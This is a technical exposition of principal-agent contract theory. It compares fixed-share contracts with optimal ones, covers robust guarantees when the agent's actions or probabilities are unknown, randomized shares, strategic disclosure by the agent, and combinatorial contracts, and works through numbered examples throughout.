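With ε = 0.1 and three actions, the numbers are:

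| Action | Expected reward R | Cost c | Welfare R − c | Smallest share that induces it | Principal gets | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 0.99 | 1 | 1.8 |

The breakpoints are 8.1/9 = 0.9 and 89.1/90 = 0.99. The principal's utility is 1 at a share of 0. It falls to 0.1 as the share approaches 0.9, jumps back to 1 at 0.9, falls to 0.1 again as the share approaches 0.99, jumps back to 1 at 0.99, and then falls to 0 as the share reaches 1. Welfare almost triples as the share rises from 0 to 1, but the agent gets all of the increase.

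Each action brings in ten times as much as the one before, but the extra cost takes up nearly all of the extra reward. To move the agent from the action that brings in 10 to the one that brings in 100, the principal has to offer him 99% of the whole reward, which leaves her 1% of 100, or 1.

Now suppose that each action leads to its own reward with certainty. The principal can pay 97.2 after a reward of 100 and nothing otherwise. The agent then breaks even on action 3, and the principal keeps the whole welfare of 2.8. As ε shrinks, the highest welfare with n actions, n − ε(n − 1), approaches n, while the best fixed share still earns her only 1. A fixed share can therefore earn as little as about 1/n of what the best contract earns.

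The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the agent's action is not really hidden. The principal can tell from a reward of 100 that he chose action 3, so she is in effect paying for the action itself. To hide the action, suppose instead that the reward is always either 0 or 100, and that the three actions produce 100 with probabilities of 1%, 10% and 100%. The expected rewards and costs are the same as before, so every share earns what it did, but no contract can now earn her more than 1. Hiding the action lowers the most she can earn by 1.8, and restricting her to a fixed share lowers it no further.

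A weak signal of the action is enough to restore the gap between the best contract and the best fixed share. Suppose action 3 yields 101 with probability 1% and 100 otherwise, while the other actions never yield 101. The principal can then pay 9,720 for a reward of 101 and nothing for any other reward. The agent's expected payment from action 3 is 97.2, which just covers his cost. The principal keeps 2.81 on average, compared with 1.01 under the best fixed share.

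This version has only three outcomes and satisfies a standard regularity condition, the monotone likelihood ratio property. It means that a higher reward is always stronger evidence that the agent chose the costlier of any two actions. The 2018 paper proves that the loss can still be a factor of n. Since three outcomes are enough for any number of actions, the loss cannot be bounded in terms of the number of outcomes alone.

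The construction relies heavily on risk neutrality. The principal has to be willing to pay 9,720 for a result worth 101. The agent has to put in 97.2 worth of effort for a 1% chance of being paid, which a salesperson who needs a steady income would refuse to do.

### How large the loss can get

The number of actions limits the loss. Let actions 1 to N be those the agent chooses at some share between 0 and 1, in increasing order of expected reward. Let αᵢ be the smallest share that induces action i, so α₁ = 0, and let A be what the principal earns from the best share.

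1. No contract can earn her more than the highest welfare of any action, because she has to cover the agent's cost.
2. At a share of 1 he chooses the action with the highest welfare, so that action is number N.
3. From action i − 1 to action i, welfare rises by (1 − αᵢ)(Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁), which is the size of the jump in her curve at that breakpoint.
4. This is at most (1 − αᵢ)Rᵢ, her utility at the breakpoint, which is at most A.
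5. The welfare of action 1 is at most R₁, which she earns at a share of 0, so it is also at most A.
6. Adding up the N terms, the highest welfare is at most N × A.

N is at most n, so the best fixed share earns at least 1/n of the highest welfare, and therefore at least 1/n of what the best contract earns. The equal-revenue setting shows that no larger fraction holds for every case with n actions.

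For the three-action example, this guarantees the principal only 4/3, but she gets 3. The proof is loose at step 4, which ignores (1 − αᵢ)Rᵢ₋₁, the amount she would get from the previous action at the same share. That amount is negligible only if the previous action brings in far less. So an example comes close to the worst case only if the expected reward grows by a large factor from each action to the next and she earns about the same at every breakpoint.

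The spread of rewards therefore also limits the loss. Let H be the ratio of the highest expected reward to the lowest one above zero. Dütting and colleagues sort the actions into groups within which the reward less than doubles, and show that the loss is at most a factor of twice the number of groups that contain an action. The number of groups grows with the logarithm of H.

Keeping the term that step 4 throws away gives a smaller constant. Since (1 − αᵢ)Rᵢ is at most A, the gain in welfare at step 3 is at most A(1 − Rᵢ₋₁/Rᵢ), which is never more than A × ln(Rᵢ/Rᵢ₋₁). The logarithms add up, so

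highest welfare ≤ A(1 + ln H)

| H | The best share earns at least |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 71% of the highest welfare |
| 2 | 59% |
| 10 | 30% |
| 100 | 18% |

In the three-action example, the positive rewards are 4 and 6, so the formula guarantees the principal at least 2.85 out of a welfare of 4, close to the 3 she actually gets. The formula cannot be improved in general, because equal-revenue cases with many closely spaced actions come arbitrarily close to it.

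The 2018 paper also proves that the loss grows no faster than the logarithm of C, the ratio of the highest cost to the lowest, excluding the free action. The logarithm is necessary in both the reward and cost bounds. With ε = ½ and ten actions, for example, expected rewards double from each action to the next, rising from 1 to 512. The highest welfare is 5.5, and the best fixed share still earns the principal 1.

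In the worst case, a nonlinear bonus scheme that never pays less for a better result hardly improves on a linear contract. Dütting and colleagues take an equal-revenue case and add a useless action, which always produces the highest reward but costs as much as it brings in. The sign that the agent took the action the principal wants is a slightly lower reward, which that action produces only occasionally. If she pays a lot for that reward, she has to pay at least as much for the highest one, and the agent switches to the useless action. She earns about 1, while a contract that can pay less for the highest reward earns her about n − 1.

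Dütting and colleagues conclude that a fixed share is far from optimal only if the agent has many actions and both expected rewards and costs vary hugely. They add that few, if any, popular versions of the model have all three features. The table supports this for jobs in which hard work brings in two or three times as much as idling, and its percentages are pessimistic because few contracts can earn the principal the whole welfare. Still, the loss may be significant in an ordinary case. In the example with six rewards, expected rewards differ by a factor of only 2.5, yet the best share earns about a third less than the best contract.

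### When a fixed share is the best contract

If there are only two outcomes and failure is worth nothing, no contract beats the best fixed share. Take any contract that pays something for failure and something for success, and suppose the agent responds with an action that succeeds with probability q and earns him T on average. Replace it with a contract that pays nothing for failure and T/q for success. His chosen action still earns him T, and every action with a lower chance of success earns him the same as before or less, so he either keeps his action or switches to one that succeeds more often. The principal's average profit per success is unchanged, so she does at least as well, unless that profit is negative, in which case she would do better to pay nothing. Because failure is worth nothing and earns no payment, the new contract is a fixed share of the reward.

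Because the salesperson makes either one sale or none, the firm's 50% commission, which earns it 30, is the best contract of any kind.

A fixed share can earn less than the best contract when failure still produces a positive reward. Suppose the agent can produce a reward of 1 for free, or a reward of 3 at a cost of 4/3. If the principal pays 4/3 for a reward of 3 and nothing otherwise, she keeps 5/3. With a fixed share, she has to give the agent at least 2/3 of the reward to make him work, since his extra effort adds only 2 to it. This leaves her with (1 − 2/3) × 3 = 1, the same as if she paid him nothing. She earns 2/3 less than under the first contract because she also gives him a share of the first unit of reward, which he would have produced anyway.

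She can avoid this by paying a share of only the part of the reward above 1. Two-thirds of that excess is 4/3 when the reward is 3 and nothing when it is 1, which is the best contract. This method does not always match the best contract. In the equal-revenue case with three certain rewards, it raises the principal's utility from 1 to 1.99, while the best contract gives her 2.8.

With two outcomes, though, the best contract is always a share of the excess over the lower reward. If the lower reward is r₁, paying a share α of only the excess saves the principal αr₁ compared with an ordinary share of α, and this saving is at most r₁. She can always earn at least r₁ by paying nothing, so the best fixed share earns at least half as much as the best contract. The 2024 survey lists it as an open question whether the loss can exceed a factor of 2 when both outcomes have positive rewards. By this argument,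 it cannot. The loss can come very close to a factor of 2, since in the equal-revenue case with two actions and ε = 0.01, the best contract earns 1.99 and the best fixed share earns 1.

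## A principal who knows only some of the agent's actions

So far the principal has known every action the agent can take. Real employers rarely do. A firm may know that its salesperson can visit customers, but not that he could also pass off a colleague's leads as his own. Carroll studies a principal who knows some of the agent's actions, including the cost and probabilities of each. The agent may have any number of others, with any probabilities and any nonnegative cost, and she has no idea how likely he is to have any of them.

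The principal has no probabilities for what else the agent might be able to do, so she cannot average over the possibilities. She instead judges a contract by its guarantee, which is the lowest expected utility it could give her across all of them.

### What a share guarantees

An extra action can hurt the principal, so it isn't obvious that she can guarantee herself anything. With a fixed share she can, for three reasons:

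1. Extra options never make the agent worse off. At a share α, his utility is at least U₀(α), the most he can get from the actions she knows.
2. His cost is never negative, so his expected payment is at least as large as his utility, and therefore at least U₀(α).
3. He receives α of every reward and she receives 1 − α, so she always gets (1 − α)/α times what he is paid.

Her guarantee is therefore

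(1 − α)/α × U₀(α)

In Carroll's example, the principal pays the agent a third of the reward and knows an action that would give the agent 400. She keeps twice what she pays, so she will get at least 800.

U₀(α) is the height of the upper envelope of the known actions. For the three-action example, in which the costly actions bring in 4 at a cost of 1 and 6 at a cost of 2, the formula gives these values:

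| Share α | She gets if her list is complete | Expected reward of the worst unknown action | Her guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 2.40 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.577 | 2.54 | 2.54 | 1.07 |
| 0.75 | 1.50 | 3.33 | 0.83 |

To find the best share exactly, take one known action with expected reward R and cost c. The guarantee it supports is

(1 − α)(αR − c)/α = R + c − αR − c/α

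The product of αR and c/α is always cR, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. That happens at α = √(c/R), and the guarantee is then (√R − √c)². Among the known actions with R > c, the principal picks the one with the largest √R − √c. This difference is 2 − 1 = 1 for moderate effort and √6 − √2, or about 1.035, for high effort, so she offers a share of √(2/6), about 0.577, and her guarantee is about 1.07.

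The worst unknown action for the principal costs the agent nothing and has an expected reward of about 2.54. At a share of 0.577, it gives him 1.46, the same as he gets from high effort. If its expected reward is slightly above 2.54, he prefers it, and the principal keeps 42% of that reward, or about 1.07. On the graph of the agent's utilities, the line for this action starts at the origin and meets the upper envelope at the offered share.

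With full knowledge, the principal could earn 3. Caution explains only part of the gap, since a share of 0.577 would still earn her 2.54 if her list of the agent's actions were complete.

Shares of 1/4 and 1/2 both earn the principal 3 if the agent has no unknown actions, but their guarantees are 0 and 1. At 1/4 the agent gains nothing from the known actions, so he would switch to any free action with even a tiny reward. Raising the share from 1/2 to 0.577 adds only 0.07 to the guarantee and lowers the principal's payoff by 0.46 if there are no unknown actions, which many principals would consider a poor trade.

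The principal's guarantee also has no sudden drops as the share changes. If her list of the agent's actions is complete, her utility drops from 3 to 2 when the share falls just below 1/2, but her guarantee is about 1 on both sides of 1/2.

For the salesperson, the formula gives a commission of zero. He brings in 20 a week without leaving his desk, and √20 is about 4.5, while √60 − √20 is only about 3.3. The firm can count on 20 if it pays no commission, but only 10.7 with the best commission aimed at customer visits. By paying no commission, it gives up the 30 it would earn from a 50% commission if it knew all his options.

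### How pessimistic the worst case is

Carroll acknowledges that an action that produces 2.54 for no effort is hard to believe in. He responds by assuming the principal knows a minimum cost for each level of expected reward. As long as each additional unit of reward raises that minimum by at least as much as the one before, a fixed share is still the best contract.

Suppose, for instance, that she knows an expected reward of R must cost the agent at least R²/20. Both known actions satisfy this. Her best share is then 0.6, and her guarantee rises to 1.6. The worst unknown action now brings in 4 at a cost of 0.8, which is moderate effort at four-fifths of its known cost. This is a realistic worry, since an agent may well find a slightly easier way to do a mediocre job.

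Carroll shows that limiting the agent to at most one unknown action leaves every contract's guarantee unchanged. The theorem fails, however, if the principal can rule out all unknown actions except small variations on the known ones.

The model is too optimistic in assuming that the agent never benefits from an action apart from his pay. Carroll extends the result to actions with modest private benefits. But if the agent could gain more from a bad action, such as stealing the output, than the best known action is worth in total, no contract guarantees the principal anything.

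It is also odd that the principal knows the exact outcome probabilities of some actions and nothing about others. Carroll defends this by arguing that the risks of a familiar action come from physical events she may understand well, while the set of everything the agent might think of is too abstract to assign probabilities to. He suggests that people who write contracts settle for something that works tolerably across many rough models of their situation, though he does not insist that they literally maximize a worst case.

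### Why no other single contract guarantees more

In the three-action example, the best contract under full knowledge pays the agent 3 when the reward is 7 and nothing otherwise. The principal earns 3.5, and the agent earns 0.5 from his best known action. If he also has a free action, unknown to the principal, that produces 7 with probability just above 1/6 and nothing otherwise, it gives him slightly more than 0.5. He therefore takes it, and the principal's expected payoff falls to about (7 − 3)/6, or 0.67.

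That guarantee holds because the principal keeps at least 4/3 of what she pays after every possible reward. After a reward of 7 she keeps exactly 4/3 of her payment, but after a reward of 1 she pays nothing and keeps more than the guarantee requires. Suppose she raises the payment after a reward of 1 to 3/7, so that she keeps exactly 4/3 of that payment too. The contract then gives the agent a fixed share, 3/7 of every reward. She still keeps 4/3 of what she pays, but the agent can now get 0.71 instead of 0.5 from the known actions, so her guarantee rises from 0.67 to 0.95. Choosing the best share raises it to 1.07.

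Carroll's proof does the same to any contract. Write w(y) for the payment after a reward of y.

1. For any contract with a positive guarantee (other than paying nothing, which is a share of zero), there are numbers κ and λ > 0 such that y − w(y) ≥ κ + λw(y) for every y, and the guarantee is exactly κ + λ times the agent's utility from his known actions. Geometrically, this inequality is a straight line that lies on or above the graph of the payments and touches it at the worst case.
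2. Raise every payment until the inequality becomes an equality. The new contract is a share of 1/(1 + λ) plus a fixed sum.
3. No payment has fallen, so the agent gets at least as much from his known actions as before, and the principal's guarantee is at least as high.
4. Drop the fixed sum. The agent's choice stays the same and the principal keeps the money.

The argument needs limited liability. Without it, selling the project to the agent would guarantee her 4, the welfare of high effort.

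### Drawing the share at random

The free action that holds the principal to 1.07 is the worst case for the share she offered, but if she knew about it in advance, she could pay nothing and keep 2.54. Carroll proved more generally that if the best share is above zero, then for any set of actions the agent might have, some contract would earn her more than her guarantee. Letting the agent choose from a menu of contracts doesn't help her, but Carroll suspected that picking the contract at random would.

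Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, confirmed that the principal can get a strictly higher guarantee by drawing at random from several shares whenever the best single share is above zero. *Optimal Robust Contract Design* and a separate project by Kambhampati, Toikka and Vohra then worked out the best lottery over shares. The two teams merged their papers into *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025).

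The principal draws a share between 0 and some top value α\*, with a density proportional to 1/(1 − α), so higher shares are more likely. The agent sees the share she has drawn before he chooses an action. Her guarantee is

U₀(α\*) / (−ln(1 − α\*))

and she picks the α\* that makes this largest. In the three-action example, α\* is about 0.70 and the guarantee is about 1.83, compared with 1.07 for a single share.

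This follows from the agent's upper envelope, whose slope at each share is the expected reward of the action he chooses there. As the share rises from 0 to α\*, his utility rises by the area under the graph of expected reward. His utility is at most zero at a share of 0, which pays him nothing, and at least U₀(α\*), which is 2.17 here, at α\*. The area is therefore at least 2.17, whatever actions he has.

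The principal keeps 1 − α of the reward at each share α. The lottery's density is proportional to 1/(1 − α), so these factors cancel when she averages over it. Her average payoff is the area under the reward curve divided by −ln(1 − α\*), or 2.17/1.19 = 1.83. An unknown action can lower the reward at some shares only by raising it at others.

The lottery raises the principal's payoff in the worst case but lowers it in the ordinary case, where her list of actions is complete. The area is then exactly 2.17, so she still averages only 1.83, while a fixed share of 0.577 would earn her 2.54. About a quarter of the time she draws a share below 1/4, at which none of the known actions is worth the agent's effort.

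The lottery protects her only if the agent's options are settled before she draws the share. If the worst case can adapt to the share she has drawn, she is back to 1.07. Kambhampati and colleagues find the first assumption reasonable when she is uncertain about, say, which agent she happens to hire, since the draw doesn't affect that. She also doesn't have to bind herself to the lottery. Against the worst set of actions, every share she might draw earns her the same, as in the equal-revenue cases, so she has no reason to go back on the draw.

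The gain from a lottery can be arbitrarily large when the only known action costs nearly as much as it brings in. A lottery can help even when the best single contract pays nothing. In one example by Kambhampati and colleagues, the principal knows a free action that brings in 1.25 and another that brings in 4 at a cost of 1. Paying nothing guarantees her 1.25, while the best lottery guarantees about 1.53. The firm with the salesperson gains nothing from a lottery, because none guarantees it more than the 20 it is guaranteed by paying no commission. The case for linear contracts still holds when lotteries are allowed. Kambhampati and colleagues prove that the principal can replace each contract in any finite lottery with one that pays a fixed share of output, keep the probabilities, and do at least as well.

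### When only the probabilities are unknown

A firm may well know what each kind of effort costs and what it brings in on average, but not how the results vary around that average. In their 2018 paper, Dütting and colleagues consider a principal who knows every action, its cost and expected reward, and which rewards can occur, but not the probability of each reward under each action. She again judges each contract by its worst case.

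A fixed share gives the principal the same expected utility whatever the probabilities are, so her guarantee from a share is her expected utility on the original curve. In the three-action example, that guarantee is 3 at either peak. Dütting and colleagues prove that no contract guarantees more than the best fixed share.

The proof uses distributions on two outcomes. Take any contract, and suppose that every action leads only to the lowest reward, 0, or the highest, 7. An action with expected reward R must then produce 7 with probability R/7. If the contract pays a after 0 and b after 7, the action pays the agent

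a + (b − a)R/7

on average. This is a fixed sum of a plus a share of (b − a)/7. Without the fixed sum, the agent would make the same choice and the principal would save a. Under these probabilities, then, the contract does no better than a fixed share, and the fixed share earns the same under all others. If b is less than a, the agent has no reason to take anything but his free action, which the principal could have had by paying nothing.

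The two extreme rewards are enough to prove the guarantee, though Dütting and colleagues also use a middle outcome and split the proof into cases. They assume that a reward of 0 is possible. If it isn't, the best contract pays the agent a share of the amount by which the reward exceeds the lowest possible reward.

Under the contract that pays 3 for a reward of 7, with the two extreme rewards, the agent's utility is 0.71 from moderate effort and 0.57 from high effort, so he chooses moderate effort and the principal gets 2.29 instead of 3.5. Much smaller errors also hurt her, because under the original probabilities he is indifferent between moderate and high effort. If moderate effort produces 7 slightly more often than she thought, her utility falls to about 2.5. To guarantee high effort whatever the probabilities, she would have to pay 3.82 for a reward of 7, which could leave her with only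 2.73.

The two theorems lead to different shares. Economists often assume a fully known list of actions and consider only linear contracts for convenience. Carroll warns that his theorem does not justify this practice, because the best share against unknown actions usually differs from the best share on the known list. The result about unknown probabilities supports the practice better, because the best share in that case is one of the peaks of the original curve.

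### An agent who chooses what to disclose

Both theorems take the principal's ignorance as given, and she is aware of it. *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (Deng and Li, 2026) studies an agent who causes that ignorance. He shows her a set of actions, she takes it for the complete list and offers the contract that looks best, and he then behaves as if the list were complete. The paper's examples are a software developer who hides a faster way of working and a sales representative who underperforms on purpose to make selling look harder than it is. The model simplifies a long relationship in which she learns about him by trial and error.

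If the principal can't check the agent's costs, he can take the whole reward. In the three-action example, he reveals only doing nothing and high effort, and claims that high effort costs him 6 when it costs 2. She concludes that she would have to give him the whole reward of 6 to get high effort. She then expects 0 whether or not she hires him, so he needs her to break the tie in his favor. If he instead claims a cost of 5.9, she strictly prefers to hire him, and he still gets 3.9 after his true cost.

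If the principal can audit the agent's costs, he must actually bear any cost he claims. He can still hide actions, mix two actions at random, or waste effort. Deng and Li work out his best strategy against a principal who offers a fixed share. In the three-action example, he discloses his true costs for expected rewards up to 6/e, about 2.2, which he can produce by sometimes making a moderate effort and sometimes doing nothing. Beyond that, he makes each further unit of reward cost him 1 − 1.66/y, where y is the expected reward he has already reached.

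That cost per extra unit is also the share at which he moves up to y, so the principal keeps 1.66/y of y, which is always 1.66. Her curve loses its peaks:

| Share α | Her utility on the true list | Her utility on the disclosed list |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 1.66 |
| 0.49 | 2.04 | 1.66 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 1.66 |
| 0.72 | 1.68 | 1.66 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The principal is indifferent among all shares from 0.25 to about 0.72. Deng and Li assume that she breaks ties in the agent's favor, so she offers the highest. The agent then produces the full expected reward of 6 at a cost of 2.69, of which 0.69 is wasted effort. Each ends up with 1.66. If she had known all his actions, she would have had 3, and he would have had 0 or 1, depending on which peak she chose.

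Deng and Li prove that an agent with auditable costs can secure at least 1/e (about 37%) of the highest possible welfare, even if the principal can use contracts of any form. If the principal offers a fixed share of the reward, the agent's disclosure never gives her more utility than full knowledge would. She can lose nearly all of that utility if his actions differ enormously in expected reward, but the worst loss grows only with the logarithm of that spread, as does the loss from using a fixed share instead of the best contract. Total welfare can be higher or lower than under full knowledge.

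The agent has to keep pretending at every share she tries, even where this lowers his utility. If she offered 1/2, he would have to produce about 3.3 and get a utility of 0.67, when his true best response would give him 1. An agent who expects to deal with her only once, or who considers each contract separately, has no reason to accept that loss, so his choices will trace out the true curve.

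## An agent who can combine several tasks

In every case so far, the agent has picked one action from a list. Much real work consists of several tasks that can be done together. A salesperson can visit customers, send out samples and follow up old orders, and he may do all, some or none of these. *Combinatorial Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2021) introduced a model of such an agent. He can carry out any set S of n tasks, and his cost c(S) is the sum of the costs of the tasks in S. The project succeeds with probability f(S), and the principal sees only whether it succeeded.

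Success is worth 1 to the principal and failure is worth nothing, so the probability of success, f(S), is also the expected reward. With only these two outcomes, no contract beats paying the agent the best fixed share of the reward, so the principal only has to choose that share, α. The agent then picks the set of tasks S that maximizes αf(S) − c(S).

Each set of tasks has its own line in the agent's graph, and his best response still follows the upper envelope. But n tasks make 2ⁿ sets. With thirty tasks there are more than a billion, too many for the principal to list and sort in order to build the hull. Her curve could also have up to 2ⁿ − 1 breakpoints, though the actual number depends on how the tasks combine.

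### Tasks that add up

In an example from Feldman's 2025 survey, three tasks cost the agent 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 and raise the chance of success by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, whatever else he does. He can therefore decide on each task separately, and he takes it if α times its contribution covers its cost. So each task has one breakpoint, its cost divided by its contribution, and the three breakpoints are 1/3, 1/2 and 0.8.

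| Share α | Tasks he does | Chance of success | His cost | Principal gets | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The principal does best by giving the agent a share of 1/2. Task 3 would add 0.1 to welfare, but she would have to raise the share by 0.3, to 0.8, to get the agent to do it. She would then pay the agent 0.15 more out of the reward she already expects, and would keep only 0.1 of the extra 0.5 from task 3.

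She can use the recursive method described earlier to find these breakpoints without listing the eight sets, because the method requires only knowing what the agent would do at a given share.

1. At a share of 0 he does nothing, and at a share of 1 he does all three tasks. Those two choices tie at 0.6/1 = 0.6.
2. At 0.6 he does tasks 1 and 2, so there are breakpoints on both sides.
3. Below 0.6, doing nothing ties with doing tasks 1 and 2 at 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. At 0.4 he does only task 1, so the method splits the range again.
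4. Below 0.4, doing nothing ties with task 1 at 1/3. There he does task 1, his choice at the upper end of the range, so 1/3 is a breakpoint.
5. Between 0.4 and 0.6, task 1 alone ties with tasks 1 and 2 at 1/2. He does both, so 1/2 is a breakpoint.
6. Above 0.6, tasks 1 and 2 tie with all three at 0.8. He does all three, so 0.8 is a breakpoint.

This takes seven questions, including the two at the ends. With k breakpoints, the method takes at most 2k + 1 questions, regardless of the number of sets. Dütting, Feldman and Gal Tzur (2023) proved in *Combinatorial Contracts Beyond Gross Substitutes* that it works for any rewards and costs.

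The stopping test must compare the agent's choice at the tested share with the set from the upper end of the range. If that share is the only breakpoint in the range, the agent breaks the tie in the principal's favor and picks the upper set. The 2023 paper has the test right, but the algorithm in Feldman's 2025 survey compares his choice with the set from the lower end and would never stop. At 1/3 the agent does task 1, which differs from doing nothing, so the algorithm would split off the range from 0 to 1/3, find a tie at 1/3 again, and repeat this forever.

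A principal can therefore find the best share quickly if the number of breakpoints grows no faster than some fixed power of n and there is a fast way to compute the agent's best response. The 2021 paper also required a fast way to get from each breakpoint to the next, but the recursive method makes this unnecessary. The number of breakpoints also affects how much data a principal needs if she has to learn a good share, as discussed later.

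### Tasks that can replace one another

Dividing the agent's utility by α does not change his choice, so he picks the set of tasks S that maximizes f(S) minus the sum of cᵢ/α over the tasks in S. A shopper solves the same problem when a basket S is worth f(S) to him and each item i has a price of cᵢ/α. Raising the agent's share α from 1/4 to 1/2 halves every price.

Economists call goods gross substitutes if raising the prices of some goods never makes a shopper drop another good whose price has stayed the same. Tea and coffee usually qualify, since a shopper won't give up coffee because tea has become more expensive, but left and right shoes do not. Feldman (2024), in *Algorithmic Contract Design*, applies this definition to tasks. Tasks whose contributions simply add up are one example.

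Another example from the 2025 survey has three tasks, which cost 0.0125, 0.0375 and 0.125. On their own they succeed with probability 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, but task 1 adds only 0.05 to the probability of success once the agent has done task 2.

| Share α | Tasks he does | Chance of success | Principal gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2375 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 1 and 2 | 0.55 | 0.4125 |
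| 0.50 | 1, 2 and 3 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The agent takes up task 1, drops it for task 2, and later returns to task 1. There are four breakpoints for three tasks, so the rule of one breakpoint per task fails.

A scoring argument from the 2021 paper still limits the number of breakpoints. It ranks the tasks by cost, from 1 (lowest) to n (highest), and scores each set by the sum of its tasks' ranks. With gross substitutes, the agent either adds a task at each breakpoint or swaps one for a higher-cost task, so the score rises by at least 1. (If several changes fall on the same share, a tiny adjustment to the costs separates them.) The score cannot exceed 1 + 2 + … + n, so there are at most n(n + 1)/2 breakpoints. In the example, the score goes from 0 to 1, 2, 3 and then 6. The bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor, because some gross-substitutes rewards have on the order of n² breakpoints.

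The agent's best response is also easy to compute. He starts with no tasks and keeps adding whichever one gains him the most, until none gains him anything. At a share of 0.3 in the example, task 2 gains him 0.1125 and task 1 gains him 0.0625, so he starts with task 2. Adding task 1 then gains him another 0.0025, so he takes it too. Adding task 3 would lose him 0.05, so he stops. This greedy procedure always finds the best set for gross substitutes. Both conditions therefore hold, so the principal can find her best share quickly.

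### Diminishing returns of other kinds

Gross substitutes are a special case of diminishing returns, or submodularity, where a task never adds more when the agent is already doing other tasks. The 2021 paper gives an example that has diminishing returns without being gross substitutes. Tasks 1 and 2 cost 0.1 each, and succeed with probability 0.3 alone or 0.5 together. Task 3 costs 0.3 and succeeds with probability 0.6, and the other two add nothing to it. At a share of 1, the agent nets 0.3 from doing tasks 1 and 2 together, and 0.3 from task 3. If task 1 cost slightly more, he would switch to task 3 and drop task 2, even though task 2's cost had not changed.

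The switch from two cheap tasks to one expensive task also defeats the scoring argument, since the score is 1 + 2 = 3 before the switch and 3 after it. Without that argument, the number of breakpoints can reach its maximum, and Dütting and colleagues construct a case in which all 2ⁿ sets appear on the envelope. They start with one task and add the others one by one. Each new task is so much more productive and expensive than the rest that the agent ignores it at low shares. As the share rises, the agent goes through every combination of the old tasks, drops them all for the new task, and then goes through the same combinations again with the new task included. If the old tasks had k breakpoints, there are now 2k + 1.

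With two tasks, task 1 could bring in 20 at a cost of 1, task 2 could bring in 200 at a cost of 20, and the two together could bring in 202. The agent takes on task 1 at a share of 0.05, switches to task 2 at about 0.106, and does both at 0.5. Dividing the rewards and costs by 202 turns the rewards into probabilities without changing these breakpoints. Three tasks built this way give 7 breakpoints, and thirty give over a billion.

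Having many breakpoints does not by itself make the problem hard, because another method might find the best share without checking them all. The problem can also be hard with only one or two breakpoints. Suppose success is worth 10, and three tasks add 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 to its probability, up to a maximum of 1. Each task costs the agent 1% of the value it would add on its own, so the costs are 0.03, 0.05 and 0.06.

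At a share of 0.01, the agent breaks even on every task as long as the total does not exceed the maximum. The principal would like him to reach it exactly, but no combination of 3, 5 and 6 makes 10. The closest he gets without exceeding it is 3 + 6 = 9, which leaves her 8.91. At a share of 0.02 he is willing to overshoot with 5 + 6 = 11, and she gets 9.8. If the tasks added 4, 5 and 6 instead, 4 + 6 would make 10, and a share of 0.01 would earn her 9.9. To choose between 0.01 and a higher share, she has to know whether some of the numbers add up to exactly 10, which is the subset-sum problem and is NP-hard. The hard part is predicting the agent's best response, and he would need to solve the same problem to find it.

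### Settling for nearly the best share

If the principal can find out what the agent would do at any given share, she can get close to the best result without finding all the breakpoints. In Dütting and colleagues' 2021 method, she tries the shares 1 − (1 − ε)ⁱ for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. With ε = 0.1 these are 0.1, 0.19, 0.271, ..., each leaving her 90% of the fraction she kept before. At the first of these shares that is at or above the best share, she keeps at least 90% of the fraction she would keep at the best share. The expected reward is no lower there, because a higher share never leads the agent to a less productive choice, so she gets at least 90% of the best result. In the example with three tasks that add up, the best share on this grid is about 0.522, which earns her 0.239 instead of 0.25.

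The number of shares to try depends on how close to 1 the best share can be. If all costs and probabilities have 20 binary digits, 132 shares are enough for ε = 0.1. According to Feldman's 2025 survey, a later version needs on the order of n²/ε questions, no matter how precise the numbers are. It works whenever extra tasks never reduce the reward.

The principal may need exponentially many questions to find the exact best share under diminishing returns. The proof uses a version of the equal-revenue setting in which exponentially many shares lead the agent to choose different sets of tasks but all earn the principal the same. A small change to one of the sets makes one share the best, and the principal learns something about only a few sets from each question.

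These results assume that the principal can look up the agent's best response to a contract. If she can only look up the success probability of one set of tasks at a time, then under diminishing returns no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee her any constant fraction of the best possible utility unless P = NP.

### Tasks that help one another

The problem gets easier when tasks help one another. Rewards are supermodular if a task's contribution never shrinks as the agent takes on other tasks. Dütting, Feldman and Gal Tzur give the examples of buying a computer and learning a new technology, which make other tasks more useful.

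Suppose two tasks cost the agent 0.1 each, and succeed with probability 0.1 alone and 0.8 together. At any share below 1, neither task is worth doing alone, but doing both is worthwhile once the agent's share reaches 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. At that share the agent goes from doing neither task to doing both, and the principal gets 0.6.

When tasks can only make each other more productive, the agent never drops one as his share rises. A task worth its cost at a lower share is still worth it at a higher one, because he gets more of the reward and any tasks he has added can only make it more productive. Each breakpoint therefore adds at least one task for good, so with n tasks there are at most n breakpoints. Finding his best response is a submodular minimization problem, which can be solved quickly. The result also holds if doing tasks together lowers their cost.

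Dütting and colleagues also describe a case where only one of the two conditions holds. The agent assigns resources to jobs, and each resource can do only one job. For any given share, a standard matching algorithm finds his best assignment, but the number of breakpoints can grow faster than any power of the number of possible assignments. The 2023 paper leaves open whether the best share is hard to find in this case. If the cost of an assignment depends only on the resource, the problem reduces to gross substitutes and is easy again.

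*Combinatorial Contracts Through Demand Types* (2026) explains why substitutes and complements both give few breakpoints. A space with one axis for the price of each task is divided into regions according to the set of tasks the agent would choose. As the agent's share α rises from 0 to 1, the prices cᵢ/α move along a straight ray from infinity to the costs cᵢ. The number of breakpoints is the number of borders between regions that this ray crosses.

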